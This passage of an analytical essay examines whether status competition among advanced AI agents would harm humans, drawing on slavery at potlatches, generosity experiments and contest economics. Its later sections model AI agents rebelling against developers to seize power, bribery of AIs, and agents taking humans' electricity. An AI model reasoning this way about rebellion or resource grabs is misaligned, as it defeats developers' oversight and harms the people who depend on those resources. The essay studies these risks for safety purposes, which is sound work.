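(1 − p + pb)/(1 + p)

The table shows the result for two values of b.

| Share that A spends on B (p) | Benefit if b = 1.5 | Benefit if b = 3 |
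|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

B's products are better than A's in both cases, but A gains by buying them only if b is above 2. If A spends everything on B, it ends up with half as much money, so each dollar has to bring more than twice the benefit.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two humans. They assume that a dollar spent on either AI agent's products always brings the buyer more benefit than a dollar spent on either human's. The rest of the argument follows from this:

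1. If an AI agent buys from a human, it can do better by spending the same money on itself, because it gets more for each dollar and keeps the money. So AI agents never buy from humans.
2. Any money that a human spends on an AI agent therefore never returns. A human who keeps spending this way has nothing left in the long run.
3. So humans don't buy from AI agents either. The AI agents trade with each other or produce for themselves, and so do the humans.

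However capable the AI agents are, they are then of no economic use to the humans.

The result depends mostly on the assumption, which has to hold at any price. But a human who couldn't sell anything could charge less, until a dollar bought more from the human than from an AI agent. Economists have long argued that a weaker producer can still find trading partners, because a stronger one has limited time and gains by concentrating on what it does best. Cai and colleagues leave different types of products to future work, so their model can't account for this.

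The model also measures only what happens in the very long run. If the town spent a tenth of its money on the laboratories' medicines each year and got none of it back, it would have about 35% left after ten years and 0.5% after fifty. This counts as a complete loss in the model, no matter how many lives the medicines saved before the money ran out.

Competition for status might bring humans back into the economy. If the agents valued some objects because a human had made them, as collectors value old master paintings, they might get more from a dollar spent on human work than from a dollar spent on one another's work.

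Even if the model is right, the humans in it are no worse off than they would be without AI, because they can still trade with each other. But the model leaves out land, electricity and other resources that humans and AI agents both need. Like the comparison with plankton, it is reassuring only if humans keep enough of these resources to support themselves.

### Would animals and weaker AI systems have the same roles?

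Animals could be possessions, instruments or bystanders, but hardly rivals or judges. They can't vote, own property or cut off an agent's electricity, so these powers, which might protect people, would protect animals only if someone used them on their behalf. The catalogue by Isaksen and colleagues includes things that humans already do to animals. Advanced agents could take over these practices or gain prestige among their peers by ending them. Most wild animals would probably remain bystanders, as they are to humans now.

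Weaker AI systems could fill all five roles. A model only slightly less capable than the contestants would be a more serious rival than any human and might be a better judge of their work. But the contestants could copy or retrain such judges to get the verdicts they wanted, so they would have reason to distrust each other's judges. Weaker systems would also make poor trophies if any agent could own an identical copy, but being easy to copy would make them convenient instruments.

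Weaker AI systems are also the obvious choice for an agent that wants to design its own inferiors. If these systems have interests of their own, they could therefore be in a worse position than humans. An agent that wanted a human to accept a low rank would have to persuade or force that person, but it might be able to rewrite a weaker AI to want no other rank.

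## How have human contests for status affected those with less power?

People have often competed with their equals for status by using humans and animals who had no chance of winning themselves. Some of these contests led people to kill the weak, and others led them to give money away. The differences between them give some idea of what would make a contest between AI agents dangerous to everyone else.

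### Slaves at the potlatch

The Tlingit, Haida, Makah and other Indigenous peoples of North America's Pacific Northwest coast hold potlatches, feasts at which the hosts give away wealth. Anthropologists have long argued about the potlatch's purpose. It was traditionally a form of government and an economic system, but it was also a contest for prestige. *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006) describes how chiefs once gave food and luxuries to neighbouring villages to impress them.

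This wealth used to include slaves, many of them prisoners of war. According to the historian Maxine Berg, slaves preserved salmon, gathered food and wood, and built and paddled canoes, and some owners prostituted them to European sailors. Slaves also passed between groups through trade, gift and theft, as part of the valuables that owners used to gain status.

Access Genealogy's *Indian Slavery and Slaves* reports that owners gave slaves away or freed them to show they could easily afford the loss. The Tlingit also killed slaves and buried them under the corner posts of new chiefs' houses, although the Haida apparently did not. Patterson's *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) calls the slaughter, freeing or donation of slaves the high point of the potlatch, and quotes a nineteenth-century writer who observed that killing a dozen slaves "merely demonstrates" a master's wealth and power.

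Suppose a slave is worth 10 units to the host. The host loses all 10 by killing the slave, freeing the slave or giving the slave to a guest. If the guests admire only the size of the sacrifice, all three displays are equally good evidence of wealth, and the host has no reason to spare the slave's life. A slight preference among the guests for hosts who freed their slaves could have saved many lives without making the contest less expensive.

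It is hard to tell how much of this slavery was about status. Patterson thinks slaves on the coast served mainly to support their masters' honour and power. Donald (1997), in *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America*, argues that slaves were also very important for their labour and as goods to exchange. The killings are the best evidence for Patterson's view, because owners who killed slaves lost their labour. But some killings may also have had religious meaning, such as the Makah practice of killing a dead chief's favourite slaves and burying them with him.

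### Honour from owning people

Patterson argues that the coast was an extreme case of a general pattern. He claims that in all slave societies, free people saw slaves as people without honour, and masters gained honour by controlling them. He bases this on a comparison of the slaveholding societies in a standard sample of 186 cultures and those where slavery was especially important.

Patterson takes his definition of honour from the anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers. Honour begins as a feeling about oneself, becomes a claim on others and ends as the respect they give. This respect is close to status.

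The Tupinamba of South America had no economic reason to enslave captives, but a captive was living proof of his master's courage in war. The Tupinamba might eat him as long as fifteen years after his capture. Captives served without guards, and escape was pointless because their own people would not take them back.

In many African societies, ambitious men competed over how many dependents they had. They could gain them through family and marriage or by acquiring slaves, and Patterson says this competition was often the only reason to acquire slaves. The Mende of West Africa also kept slaves for their labour, but treated them so well that outsiders had trouble telling them from free people. Even so, slaves had to bow and cringe when greeting their masters, and old slaves never received the respect that other old people did.

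Owners had a reason to keep their dependents alive when they competed by having many of them, and a reason to get rid of them when they competed by showing how much they could lose without hardship.

An owner's honour could also give a slave some protection from other people. Among the Anglo-Saxons in the seventh century, a man who raped a household slave owed 12 shillings if her master was a nobleman and 6 if her master was a commoner. The master apparently received the money. The fine gave outsiders a reason not to attack a nobleman's slave, but it did not protect her from the nobleman himself.

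Patterson's most useful comparison is between Toradja tribes in central Celebes (now Sulawesi) that had many slaves and those that had none. In the slaveholding tribes, free people thought work was dishonourable, chiefs were more autocratic, and children grew up to be more authoritarian. Slavery therefore seems to have changed how free people treated one another. But Patterson relies on the impressions of two ethnographers, and the tribes may have differed for other reasons.

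Patterson has strong evidence that masters gained honour from slaves, but it is weaker evidence that they usually kept slaves for that purpose. Most of the honour could have been a by-product of slavery that was profitable anyway. Historians returned to the question in *On Human Bondage*, a collection edited by Bodel and Scheidel that ends with a response from Patterson.

Patterson's history supports Allen Wood's reply to Hegel, since most masters got the recognition they wanted from other masters and from free people without slaves. The exception was the plantation colonies of the Caribbean, where nearly every free person was a master and there was almost no one else to impress. According to Patterson, the masters there gave up all claims to honour and indulged their appetites, and those who made a fortune returned to Europe to show it off.

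This did not help the slaves, whose masters still worked them brutally for profit. Ending a status contest protects the weak only from the harm the contest causes.

### Animals on display

People use animals for display in many of the same ways. They hang the heads of animals they have shot on their walls, stage cockfights, and breed flat-faced dogs that win prizes at shows but often struggle to breathe. A prize-winning dog or racehorse may get better food and medical care than most animals, but its owner has less reason to provide that care once it stops winning.

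A display can also help some of the less powerful and harm others. Hardy and Van Vugt describe a Melanesian people who hold a feast after a relative's death. The most valued food is turtle meat, presumably because hunting turtles is dangerous and takes a long time, so serving it is good evidence of the quality of the family's men. The feast gives the guests an excellent meal but requires killing turtles.

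Animals can benefit when people respect them. Patterson notes that millions of people in India honour the cow every day, and someone who lives among these people could presumably gain respect by treating cows well. But cows have no say in whether this continues.

### Competing to be generous

People can also gain status by giving. In what Hardy and Van Vugt call competitive altruism, people try to outdo one another in generosity because the resulting status later brings benefits such as better partners.

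In their first experiment, 66 students played in groups of three. Each student had 100 pence to divide between a private fund and a group fund. The researchers doubled the money in the group fund and divided it equally, so a student who gave a penny lost a third of it, while the other two members gained two thirds of a penny each. In half of the groups, everyone then saw what the others had given. The biggest givers earned less than the other students, an average of 146 pence compared with 166.

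When students could see the gifts, those who gave more received higher status ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and groups chose 82% of the biggest givers as leader. When students could not see the gifts, there was no clear correlation between giving and status, and groups chose 36% of the biggest givers as leader, about what chance would produce. In the next round, students whose gifts were public gave an average of 68 pence, compared with 57 for the others.

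The status ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Students who saw no gifts could not have rewarded the givers. Two of the six ratings also measured how good each member was at earning money for the group, which is nearly the same as measuring how much they gave. The rise in giving is better evidence, because students changed their behaviour once they knew that others could see it.

The second experiment used better questions, about status, respect and influence. In groups of three, 150 students could each take any amount from a shared pool of 500 pence. If a group took more than 500 pence in total, its members got nothing. Everyone saw what the others had taken, then rated them from 1 to 7 and said how much they would like each one as a partner in another paid task.

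| Student's place in the group | Status | Preference as partner |
|---|---|---|
| Took the least | 5.18 | 5.77 |
| Took the middle amount | 4.61 | 4.93 |
| Took the most | 3.87 | 3.21 |

Smithsonian Magazine's *A Game Where Nice Guys Finish First* reports a similar result from research on social networks, in which people much preferred to connect with those who cooperated.

These results are encouraging, but the people who gained from the generosity also awarded the status. The students were also equals and could choose a different leader or partner. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that contestants would be generous to people who couldn't award them status.

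Other research suggests that generosity to outsiders can lower a person's status. In an experiment in *Do "nice guys finish last"?*, people who shared with both their own group and outsiders seemed less prestigious and less dominant than people who shared only with their own group. In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the psychologist Robert Livingston says that generosity raises prestige but makes a person look "not so tough", a disadvantage when groups compete.

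If the five laboratory agents saw themselves as a group and the townspeople as outsiders, they might win more respect by giving computing time to one another than by giving electricity to the town. The agents would then often be generous to one another, but the town would benefit little.

### Help that others can see

Even when people competing for status help the right people, they may choose help that is easy to notice over help that does more good. Hardy and Van Vugt note that men in Micronesia sometimes fish by torchlight when other methods would be more efficient. Torch fishing is highly visible and takes a lot of skill and time, so it advertises a man's ability and willingness to work.

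Suppose a laboratory agent can spend 10 units of power on the town. Repairing leaking water pipes would be worth 30 units to the town, but only a fifth of the agent's peers would hear about it. A hospital wing with the agent's name on it would be worth 15, and all of the agent's peers would hear about it. If they admire an agent in proportion to the good they know it has done, the repairs earn 30 × 0.2 = 6 units of admiration and the wing earns 15, so the agent builds the wing.

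The town is better off than if the agent had kept the power for itself, but it gets only half the possible benefit. If more than half of the agent's peers were going to learn about the repairs, the agent would choose the repairs instead. Publishing reliable figures on how much each project helped could therefore make the contest more useful, even if the agents cared just as much about rank.

This would work less well if the agents admired sacrifice instead of results. *Nice Guys Finish First*, the published version of Hardy and Van Vugt's work, has a different third experiment, which found that altruists gain more status the more they give up. An agent judged only on how much it gave up would do better to spend 20 units on the hospital wing than 10 on the pipes. At the potlatch, a host could earn respect with a sacrifice that helped nobody.

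People also give publicly to outsiders when it makes them look good. In an Icelandic saga that Patterson retells, a slave called Atli looks after a shipwrecked crew all winter at his master's expense, without asking permission. When his master demands an explanation, Atli says he wanted to show how rich and generous a man must be if his own slave dares to do this. The delighted master frees him and gives him a farm. It is only a story, but it describes a contest for status that benefited both the crew and the slave because the master wanted to look generous.

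### Power without respect

Someone may treat others badly because they have power but not the respect they want. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) tested this in *The destructive nature of power without status*. They told 213 students that they were working with a partner in an imaginary consulting firm. Some students became "Idea Producers", a role that other students supposedly admired. Others became "Workers", who checked for typing errors, a role that other students supposedly looked down on.

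Every student then chose tasks that their partner had to complete to enter a draw for $50. The list had ten tasks, including five that other students had rated as fairly demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. In the low-power version, the partner could respond to tasks they disliked by removing the student from the draw. In the high-power version, the partner could not do this, so having power in this experiment largely meant being safe from retaliation.

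Students with power but low status chose an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks, compared with 0.67 for those with both power and high status (p = 0.03). Among students whose partners could retaliate, status made no clear difference. Students with both power and high status weren't clearly more demeaning than students without power, so power alone doesn't explain the result.

The difference was modest, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The tasks were also mild, and one of the five was counting backwards from 500 in sevens. A limited search found no direct replication. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes later work that found the same risk in companies, but Fast, Halevy and Galinsky were among its authors.

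Related findings about power and rank have not always replicated. A large replication project found no evidence for the effect reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, that power changes how well people take another person's perspective. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) repeated two well-known field studies and found no evidence that people of higher social class behave less ethically. Fast and colleagues' result is plausible, but a single experiment with a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence for it.

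Their low-status students also had a low rank, but it was not under threat. Reh, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2018), in *Keeping (future) rivals down*, come closer to testing insecurity. They found that people undermine coworkers who seem likely to threaten their future status, partly out of envy, and they replicated this with new data. The victims are rising rivals, not the people at the bottom. An insecure laboratory agent might therefore be most dangerous to a weaker AI system that was improving quickly.

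There is also some evidence that people with an assured position are more generous. In the third experiment of *Giving for Glory*, the researchers told some of the 57 students that they were their group's coordinator, whose only duty was to pass on the results. In each round, students could invest 300 pence in the group or keep it all. Coordinators invested 81% of the time and ordinary members 65%. But the coordinators may have given more because they felt responsible for the group. Also, nobody was trying to take the role from them.

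### What separated harm from benefit?

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but what the contestants' peers admired seems to have mattered most, because it determined whether harming or helping the weak earned any respect. Other conditions affected how much a contestant could lose by harming them.

Suppose a display would raise a laboratory agent's rank, which is worth 6 units to the agent, but the town would lose 20 units. The agent has a reason to go ahead unless it expects to lose more than 6. If townspeople would respond by moving away and taking 8 units of business with them, the agent won't go ahead. A fine of 30 units would also deter it, but only if the chance of being fined was above one in five. If its peers despised such displays, the agent would have nothing to gain and no fine would be necessary.

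The students in Hardy and Van Vugt's experiments could choose other partners, whereas a Tupinamba captive had nowhere to go. Most slaves were somewhere in between. In nearly all slaveholding societies, masters held out the hope of freedom, and Patterson thinks this motivated slaves more than any whip. But masters usually decided who could leave, so the prospect of freedom also helped them control their slaves.

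Punishment by outsiders worked badly when the outsiders sided with the powerful. In classical Greece, outrageously insulting a slave was an offence. But slaves could not bring charges, and a free person who brought one faced a stiff penalty if less than a fifth of the court agreed. The court consisted of citizens, and Patterson concludes that the law must have had little practical effect. In the example above, these conditions would bring the chance of a fine close to zero.

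Outsiders can also punish the wrong thing. Canada banned the potlatch itself from 1885 to 1951, and charged 45 people after raiding one in 1921. The ban made the ceremony's gift-giving a crime, and some First Nations saw it as an attempt to wipe out their traditions.

The evidence about secure rank is the weakest of all. The experiments suggest that people treat others better when they have respect and don't fear losing it. But many slaveholders were greatly respected by their peers and still degraded their slaves. Security may remove one motive for cruelty, but it won't help much if peers respect cruelty.

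### Which of these mechanisms need humans?

A potlatch requires only an audience, a custom that giving up valuable things earns respect, and contestants who benefit from that respect, so it doesn't depend on human feelings. A laboratory agent that wanted rank only to attract partners would have as much reason to take part as a proud chief. However, agents that could inspect one another's resources would keep up such displays only if the custom had come to matter in its own right.

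Patterson's thesis is partly about emotion. He describes the pleasure of having another person live only for oneself, which masters grew used to as children in the care of slave nannies. An AI agent might have nothing like this feeling, unless it had picked it up from human writing or its training. But it could still claim honour, and receive it from others, without the feeling. If agents admired those with the most dependents, as many African societies did, they would have a reason to collect humans or weaker AI systems even if owning them brought no pleasure.

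Competitive altruism is probably the mechanism that carries over best to AI agents. Human generosity often depends on kinship or on the hope of a favour in return, and the townspeople could offer neither to a far more capable agent. Competitive altruism needs only observers who prefer generous partners, and they don't have to feel grateful, because generosity can be useful evidence of how a partner will behave. But the *CoopEval* results suggest that current AI agents may not use this evidence well.

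Fast and colleagues' explanation depends much more on human psychology. They suggest that people resent not being respected, and that power frees them to act on their resentment. An agent without such feelings might still harm the weak in public if it couldn't win prestige and wanted to look dangerous to its rivals. The threat of retaliation could restrain even an agent with no emotions, as long as it had something to lose.

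Slaves and masters also belonged to the same species and had the same abilities. Slaves could learn their masters' language, run their farms, revolt, and sometimes join free society. Animals could do none of these things, and humans living among much more advanced agents might be in a position closer to theirs. The Mende slave and the saga's overseer therefore resemble AI systems only slightly weaker than the contestants more than they resemble the people in the town.

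Human masters also couldn't rewrite what their slaves wanted, whereas agents might be able to do this to weaker AI systems. Patterson finds no evidence that any group of slaves ever accepted their masters' low opinion of them, and argues that the slaves' desire for dignity forced masters to offer them a way to freedom.

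## Would the contest consume what humans need?

A contest for status could harm humans even if no agent wanted to own or humiliate anyone. In the laboratory example, the town could run short of electricity because the agents were bidding against one another. The harm would depend on how much the contest used up and whether the agents left humans a share.

### A wish that growth can't satisfy

An agent that wants to cure a disease may need a lot of computing power, but it can stop once it has the cure. An agent that wants to rank first has no such stopping point, because the amount it needs depends on what its rivals have. If it doubles its computing power and they double theirs, its rank stays the same, and it has as much reason to buy more as before.

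A few ambitious agents could be enough to draw the rest into the contest. Amegashie (2024) models people who differ in how much they care about status, and finds that when a few become more status-conscious and put in more effort, others who care less about status respond. *Cardinal Sins?*, a study of conspicuous consumption, finds that people who care about status mostly consume more than they otherwise would, and that this is inefficient.

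However, an agent that also wants other things will stop acquiring power when the extra chance of winning is no longer worth what it must give up.

### How much a contest uses up

Economists often study this with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, explains in detail. Suppose n equal agents compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. An agent that spends x while its rivals spend Y between them expects to gain

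xV/(x + Y) − x

It does best to keep spending until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when YV/(x + Y)² = 1. If all the agents spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n². Total spending is then

V(n − 1)/n

The table shows the results for a prize worth 100 units.

| Agents | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected gain |
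|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

The five laboratory agents would together spend 80 units competing for 100. If they drew lots instead, each would gain 20 units on average, rather than 4. As Corchón points out, equal contestants would all be better off if someone banned the contest.

The agents in this model want only the prize. If they also cared about their lead, they would spend more. If each agent has a rank weight of β and compares its net gain with the average of its rivals', total spending is V(n − 1 + β/(1 + β))/n. For five agents, that is 80 units at β = 0, 90 at β = 1 and about 98 at β = 10. Caring about their lead therefore makes the contest more wasteful, but with five agents most of the waste would occur anyway.

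Contestants can spend even more when selection favours those who do better than their rivals. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that evolutionarily stable behaviour in this contest differs from what ordinary self-interest would predict, and may use up more than the prize is worth.

Other versions of the contest are less wasteful. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies two sides that fight a series of battles and proves that their expected total effort is always less than the value of the prize. One reason is that a side that has fallen behind has less to gain by fighting on. But the paper's upper limit on effort approaches the full value of the prize as the minimum number of battles increases, so the result gives little reassurance about very long contests.

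In all these models, the value of the prize largely determines how much the agents spend. A contract's value depends on what the client will pay, but if an agent wants rank for its own sake, the value of that rank is whatever the agent would give up to have it. This could be nearly everything the agent owns, and it could grow as the agent gets richer, even though first place itself hasn't changed.

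But spending on a contest isn't necessarily wasted. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value to society, which a planner would stop, from contests such as research and development, which a planner might subsidise. The town might gain a lot if the laboratories spent their 80 units on medical research, but not if they spent them on pointless computations.

### Would the agents spare a billionth?

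Very advanced agents might control so much that humans could live on a tiny fraction of it. Some people therefore expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone, since the rest of the solar system is so much bigger. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that they wouldn't. If AIs built a shell around the Sun to capture its light, leaving a hole so that sunlight could reach Earth would lose them about 0.45 billionths of it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18, which he wouldn't send even though it is the same fraction of his wealth.

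This argument is about AIs that don't care about humans, a condition raised in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. Such an AI places no value on humans, so even a tiny sacrifice for them is too much. The comparison with Arnault is less convincing for an AI that cares a little, because Arnault could receive millions of requests for $77, but there is only one Earth.

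A wish for rank could make a difference here if it turned a trivial sacrifice into a serious one. The following calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows how such a contest would work. Suppose an agent with resources a competes with a rival with resources b, and its chance of winning is

a^m/(a^m + b^m)

where m measures how sensitive the contest is to differences in resources. If the two are equal, each has a 50% chance. If one of them then gives up a fraction ε of its resources, its chance falls by about mε/4, as long as mε is small. The table shows what it would lose by giving up a billionth.

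| Sensitivity (m) | Fall in the chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000025 |
| 1,000 | 0.000025 |
| 1 million | 0.025 |
| 1 billion | 23 |
| 10 billion | 50 |

At m = 1, an agent would refuse to make the gift only if it valued human survival less than one four-billionth as much as first place. Even at m = 1 million, it would make the gift if it cared very slightly about humans. The gift becomes a serious sacrifice only if m is enormous.

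If the agent with more resources always wins, an agent that is tied with its rival will lose if it gives anything away. Agents might compete in this way if they could measure one another's resources perfectly. But a tiny gift would change the outcome only if the rivals were almost exactly level, as identical copies of one model with identical budgets might be. An agent that was 1% ahead could give away a billionth of its resources and still be ahead.

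An agent that cares about the size of its lead has less reason to refuse to give up a small amount of resources than one that cares about winning. Suppose its utility is U = x + β(x − y), where x is what it has, y is what its rival has, and β is how much weight it puts on its lead. Giving up ε then lowers its utility by (1 + β)ε. At β = 10, giving up a billionth lowers its utility by eleven billionths, which is still almost nothing.

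If all the contestants give up the same fraction of their resources, none loses rank, however sensitive rank is to small differences in resources. A status-seeking agent that cared a little about humans would therefore have a reason to support a rule that bound every contestant, even if it wouldn't make the sacrifice alone.

The town in the laboratory example needs far more than a billionth. Suppose the region has 100 units of electricity, the town needs 10, and the five agents could take all 100, or 20 each. If one agent alone supplied the town, it would have 10 left, and its chance against any one rival would fall from 50% to 33% at m = 1, and to about 0.1% at m = 10. If each agent gave up 2 units instead, they would all have 18, and their chances against each other would stay at 50%. But an agent that secretly kept its 2 units would have a 74% chance against each of the others at m = 10,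 so the agreement would need to be enforced.

Humans may therefore be in more danger while they and the agents still depend on the same power stations than they would be once the agents had most of the Sun's light.

### Keeping your resources but losing your share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompete." In the first, the winners gradually take the losers' resources until the losers die out. In the second, the losers survive and may keep everything they had, but they control an ever smaller share of the total. For example, if a group kept its 10 units of a resource while the total supply grew from 100 units to 10,000, its share would fall from 10% to 0.1%.

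Bostrom calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because the efficient winners, which might be joyless or not conscious, would consume resources that other beings could have used better. The same objection applies to agents that use up a galaxy's resources competing for first place. But for the townspeople, a shrinking share would be far better than losing the electricity they need.

Whether they kept that electricity would depend largely on what they owned. If the town owned a power station that produced its 10 units, it could keep its power however high the agents bid, and sell any surplus at a high price. But if it had to buy its power, an income of 10 would buy all 10 units at a price of 1 each, and only 2 units if the agents bid the price up to 5. The town would have as much money as before, but the agents would get most of the electricity it needed.

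Ownership protects humans only if the agents respect it, and Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that they would. Powerful agents might rob weaker ones openly, or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. Property rights also don't cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of those in space.

Goodwill might not be enough either. Bostrom imagines a million individuals who all want beings like themselves to exist in the distant future. Each knows its own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends its money on something else, and such beings disappear. In the same way, the five laboratory agents could all want the town to survive but each leave the others to pay for it.

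Bostrom also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the powerful fight over resources and rival coalitions, needing allies, might bargain with weaker beings for their support. If advanced minds could prove that their commitment to an alliance was permanent, the weaker members of the winning side might be safe forever. The town could make such a deal only if it had something a coalition wanted.

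### More rankings, and rules for the worst ones

There is a reasonable case that status contests tend to become less harmful over time. Tarko acknowledges that contests over position become more prominent as societies get richer and meet people's basic needs, but in his model markets split up the worst contests and tend to eliminate some positional goods altogether. Governments, by contrast, often try to prop up a single hierarchy. On this view, an official board that ranked all the laboratories would be a mistake, and the town should welcome rival boards.

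In the contest model, whether this would help depends on how much agents value first place in a small ranking. Ten agents competing for one prize worth 100 spend 90 units in total. If they split into five pairs, and each pair competes for a prize worth 20, each pair spends 10 and the total falls to 50. But if first place in a small ranking is worth as much to an agent as first place in the big one, each pair spends 50 and the total rises to 250. The agents are still better off, because five of them now win something they value at 100, but the town is worse off because the agents use almost three times as much electricity.

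Splitting a ranking can also shift competitive pressure onto those lower down. Sanesi (2026) models a society in which the middle class competes separately with the poor and with the rich. When the poor compete harder, the middle class has to spend more to stay ahead of them and has less left to challenge the rich, who can then keep their position while spending less. A top-ranked laboratory agent might similarly gain by getting its closest rivals to focus on staying ahead of weaker AI systems.

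Outsiders can also make rules against harmful contests. *Efficient status seeking* (Congleton, 1989) argues that societies tend to move away from wasteful status games, although not inevitably. In an essay on the paper, the writer Rob Henderson describes two pressures behind this shift. People harmed by a contest they aren't part of have a reason to suppress it, as societies did with duelling, street racing and destructive potlatches. Status-seekers also often prefer games that offer something besides status. A charity ball, for example, lets guests show off their wealth while raising money for a cause they may care about.

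Societies can strengthen the second pressure with prizes, grants and titles for useful work. The town could do the same for the laboratories if the agents cared about its prizes.

Congleton's hard case is a contest that involves a whole society, such as one over wealth or religious zeal. Hardly anyone is outside it, and those who drop out lose status and often income. People may keep competing in a game they privately dislike, and may even try to prove their loyalty by punishing those who leave. AI agents that could read one another's motives might be able to stop, because they would discover how many others wanted to.

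### Who would enforce the rules?

In each of Congleton's examples of suppression, the outsiders had more power than the contestants. Governments could arrest duellists and street racers, and Canada could ban potlatches because it was much stronger than the First Nations that held them. These cases provide little evidence about what happens when the outsiders are weak. The town could complain about the laboratories' use of electricity, but much more advanced agents might not have to listen.

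The agents could also limit the contest for their own sake. Since five equal agents spend a total of 80 units for the chance to win 100, they would all gain by agreeing to spend only 1 unit each. Each would have the same chance of winning as before, and the town would have another 75 units of electricity.

But such an agreement would protect the town only by accident, because the agents' aim is to save their own resources. They might switch to a contest that used fewer of those resources but harmed others. For example, they might save a lot of electricity by competing instead over who could divert the most water from the town's river.

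Some contestants would also oppose any limit. Corchón shows that in a contest between two agents, one of them does better by competing than by tossing a coin for the prize if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does. So the agent that cared most about rank might be the hardest to persuade to accept a limit.

A tax might be easier for the agents to accept than a ban. In Corchón's version of the model, an agent that has to pay twice as much for each unit of effort puts in half as much effort, so its total bill stays the same. Suppose the town doubled the price of the laboratories' electricity with a tax. The agents would use 40 units instead of 80 and pay in tax what the other 40 used to cost. Their chances of winning and their expected gains would stay the same, and the town would have more electricity and more money.

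This works so well because the agents are equal and buy the electricity only to compete. When contestants differ, some may end up worse off. In *Cardinal Sins?*, the choices that would be best for society can leave the rich worse off, because they have to pay for the harm they do to those below them, as a factory might have to pay for polluting a river. Rich contestants would then have a reason to resist the tax, and they would be best able to.

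Bostrom also prefers taxes and subsidies to an outright ban, but argues that local rules would not last. If one region held its agents back, agents elsewhere would grow faster and eventually overtake them. He concludes that such rules could last only under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government.

If the laboratories competed only with one another, a local rule might be enough. If they also cared how they ranked against laboratories in other regions, they would have a reason to break the rule or move away. A singleton could stop this, but it would protect the town only if whoever controlled it wanted to. Humans would have the best chance of setting its rules while they still had the power to enforce them.

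### Agents that are easier to satisfy

If outsiders can't control the contest, developers might be able to give agents preferences that make it less dangerous. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to dislike risking their resources, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. An AI like this could be willing to accept a small offer in a bargain, even if its goals were bad.

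Forethought's main example is an AI that values having w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose the value an AI places on money rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1, even if the AI owns the universe. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of seizing everything and otherwise gets nothing. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, an offer of about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day spread over time. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need an offer of more than half of the universe to cooperate.

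An outsider also couldn't easily bribe such an AI. If it thought there was at most a 50% chance that the outsider would pay, it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to the outsider's offer of the whole universe.

But the formula depends only on the AI's own wealth. Suppose a laboratory agent also values finishing first at B, on the same scale. If it cooperates, its developers are certain to pay it enough that its wealth is worth almost 1 to it, and it has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, for an expected value of about 1 + 0.2B. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of getting both the wealth and first place, for an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5B. So it rebels if B is above about 1.7.

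Above that point, no payment is large enough, because money can never be worth more than 1 to the agent. Its developers would have to offer it a better chance of first place, which they couldn't offer to all five agents. An outsider might also be able to bribe it with first place. With B = 0.1, cooperating is worth 1.02 and rebelling only 0.55, so an agent with a weak wish for rank would still cooperate.

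A wish for rank can also make agents take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose each of the five agents can choose either $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and the richest ranks first. If they all take the $40, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 20% chance of first place. If one gambles while the others take the $40, its chance of finishing first is 50%. An agent that cared only about finishing first would therefore gamble, and the others would have a reason to do the same.

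Staab (2020), in *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games*, finds something similar in an evolutionary model where individuals do best when they don't all act alike. Once they can see how much others consume, the types that survive are willing to gamble to set themselves apart, even though each extra unit of consumption is worth less to them than the last, which would normally make them cautious.

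Developers could test for this problem by offering an agent the same gambles with and without information about how its rivals were doing. In Forethought's initial experiments, caution learned from small gambles carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically large ones. An agent might also be cautious when alone and reckless when in second place. Small payments won't restrain an AI that is almost certain it could seize power, as Forethought acknowledges, and this limit applies whether or not the AI cares about rank.

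A related idea is for developers to satisfy an agent's unintended wants whenever this takes few resources, as long as nobody has caught the agent undermining them. The agent would then have less reason to undermine them, just as people who have enough to eat have less reason to steal food. If agents want high scores from a grader, developers can give every agent a high score, but they can't give every agent first place. Satisfying the easier wants could even make matters worse, because an agent that wanted both high scores and high rank would have only rank left to pursue once its scores were safe.

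However, some preferences about relative standing take few resources to satisfy. Five agents that dislike being behind but gain nothing from being ahead would all be content with equality. If developers couldn't remove an agent's concern for its standing, they might still be able to shape it into this milder form. The five laboratories could then share the electricity equally and leave the town its 10 units, but if one pulled ahead, the others would have a reason to start competing again.
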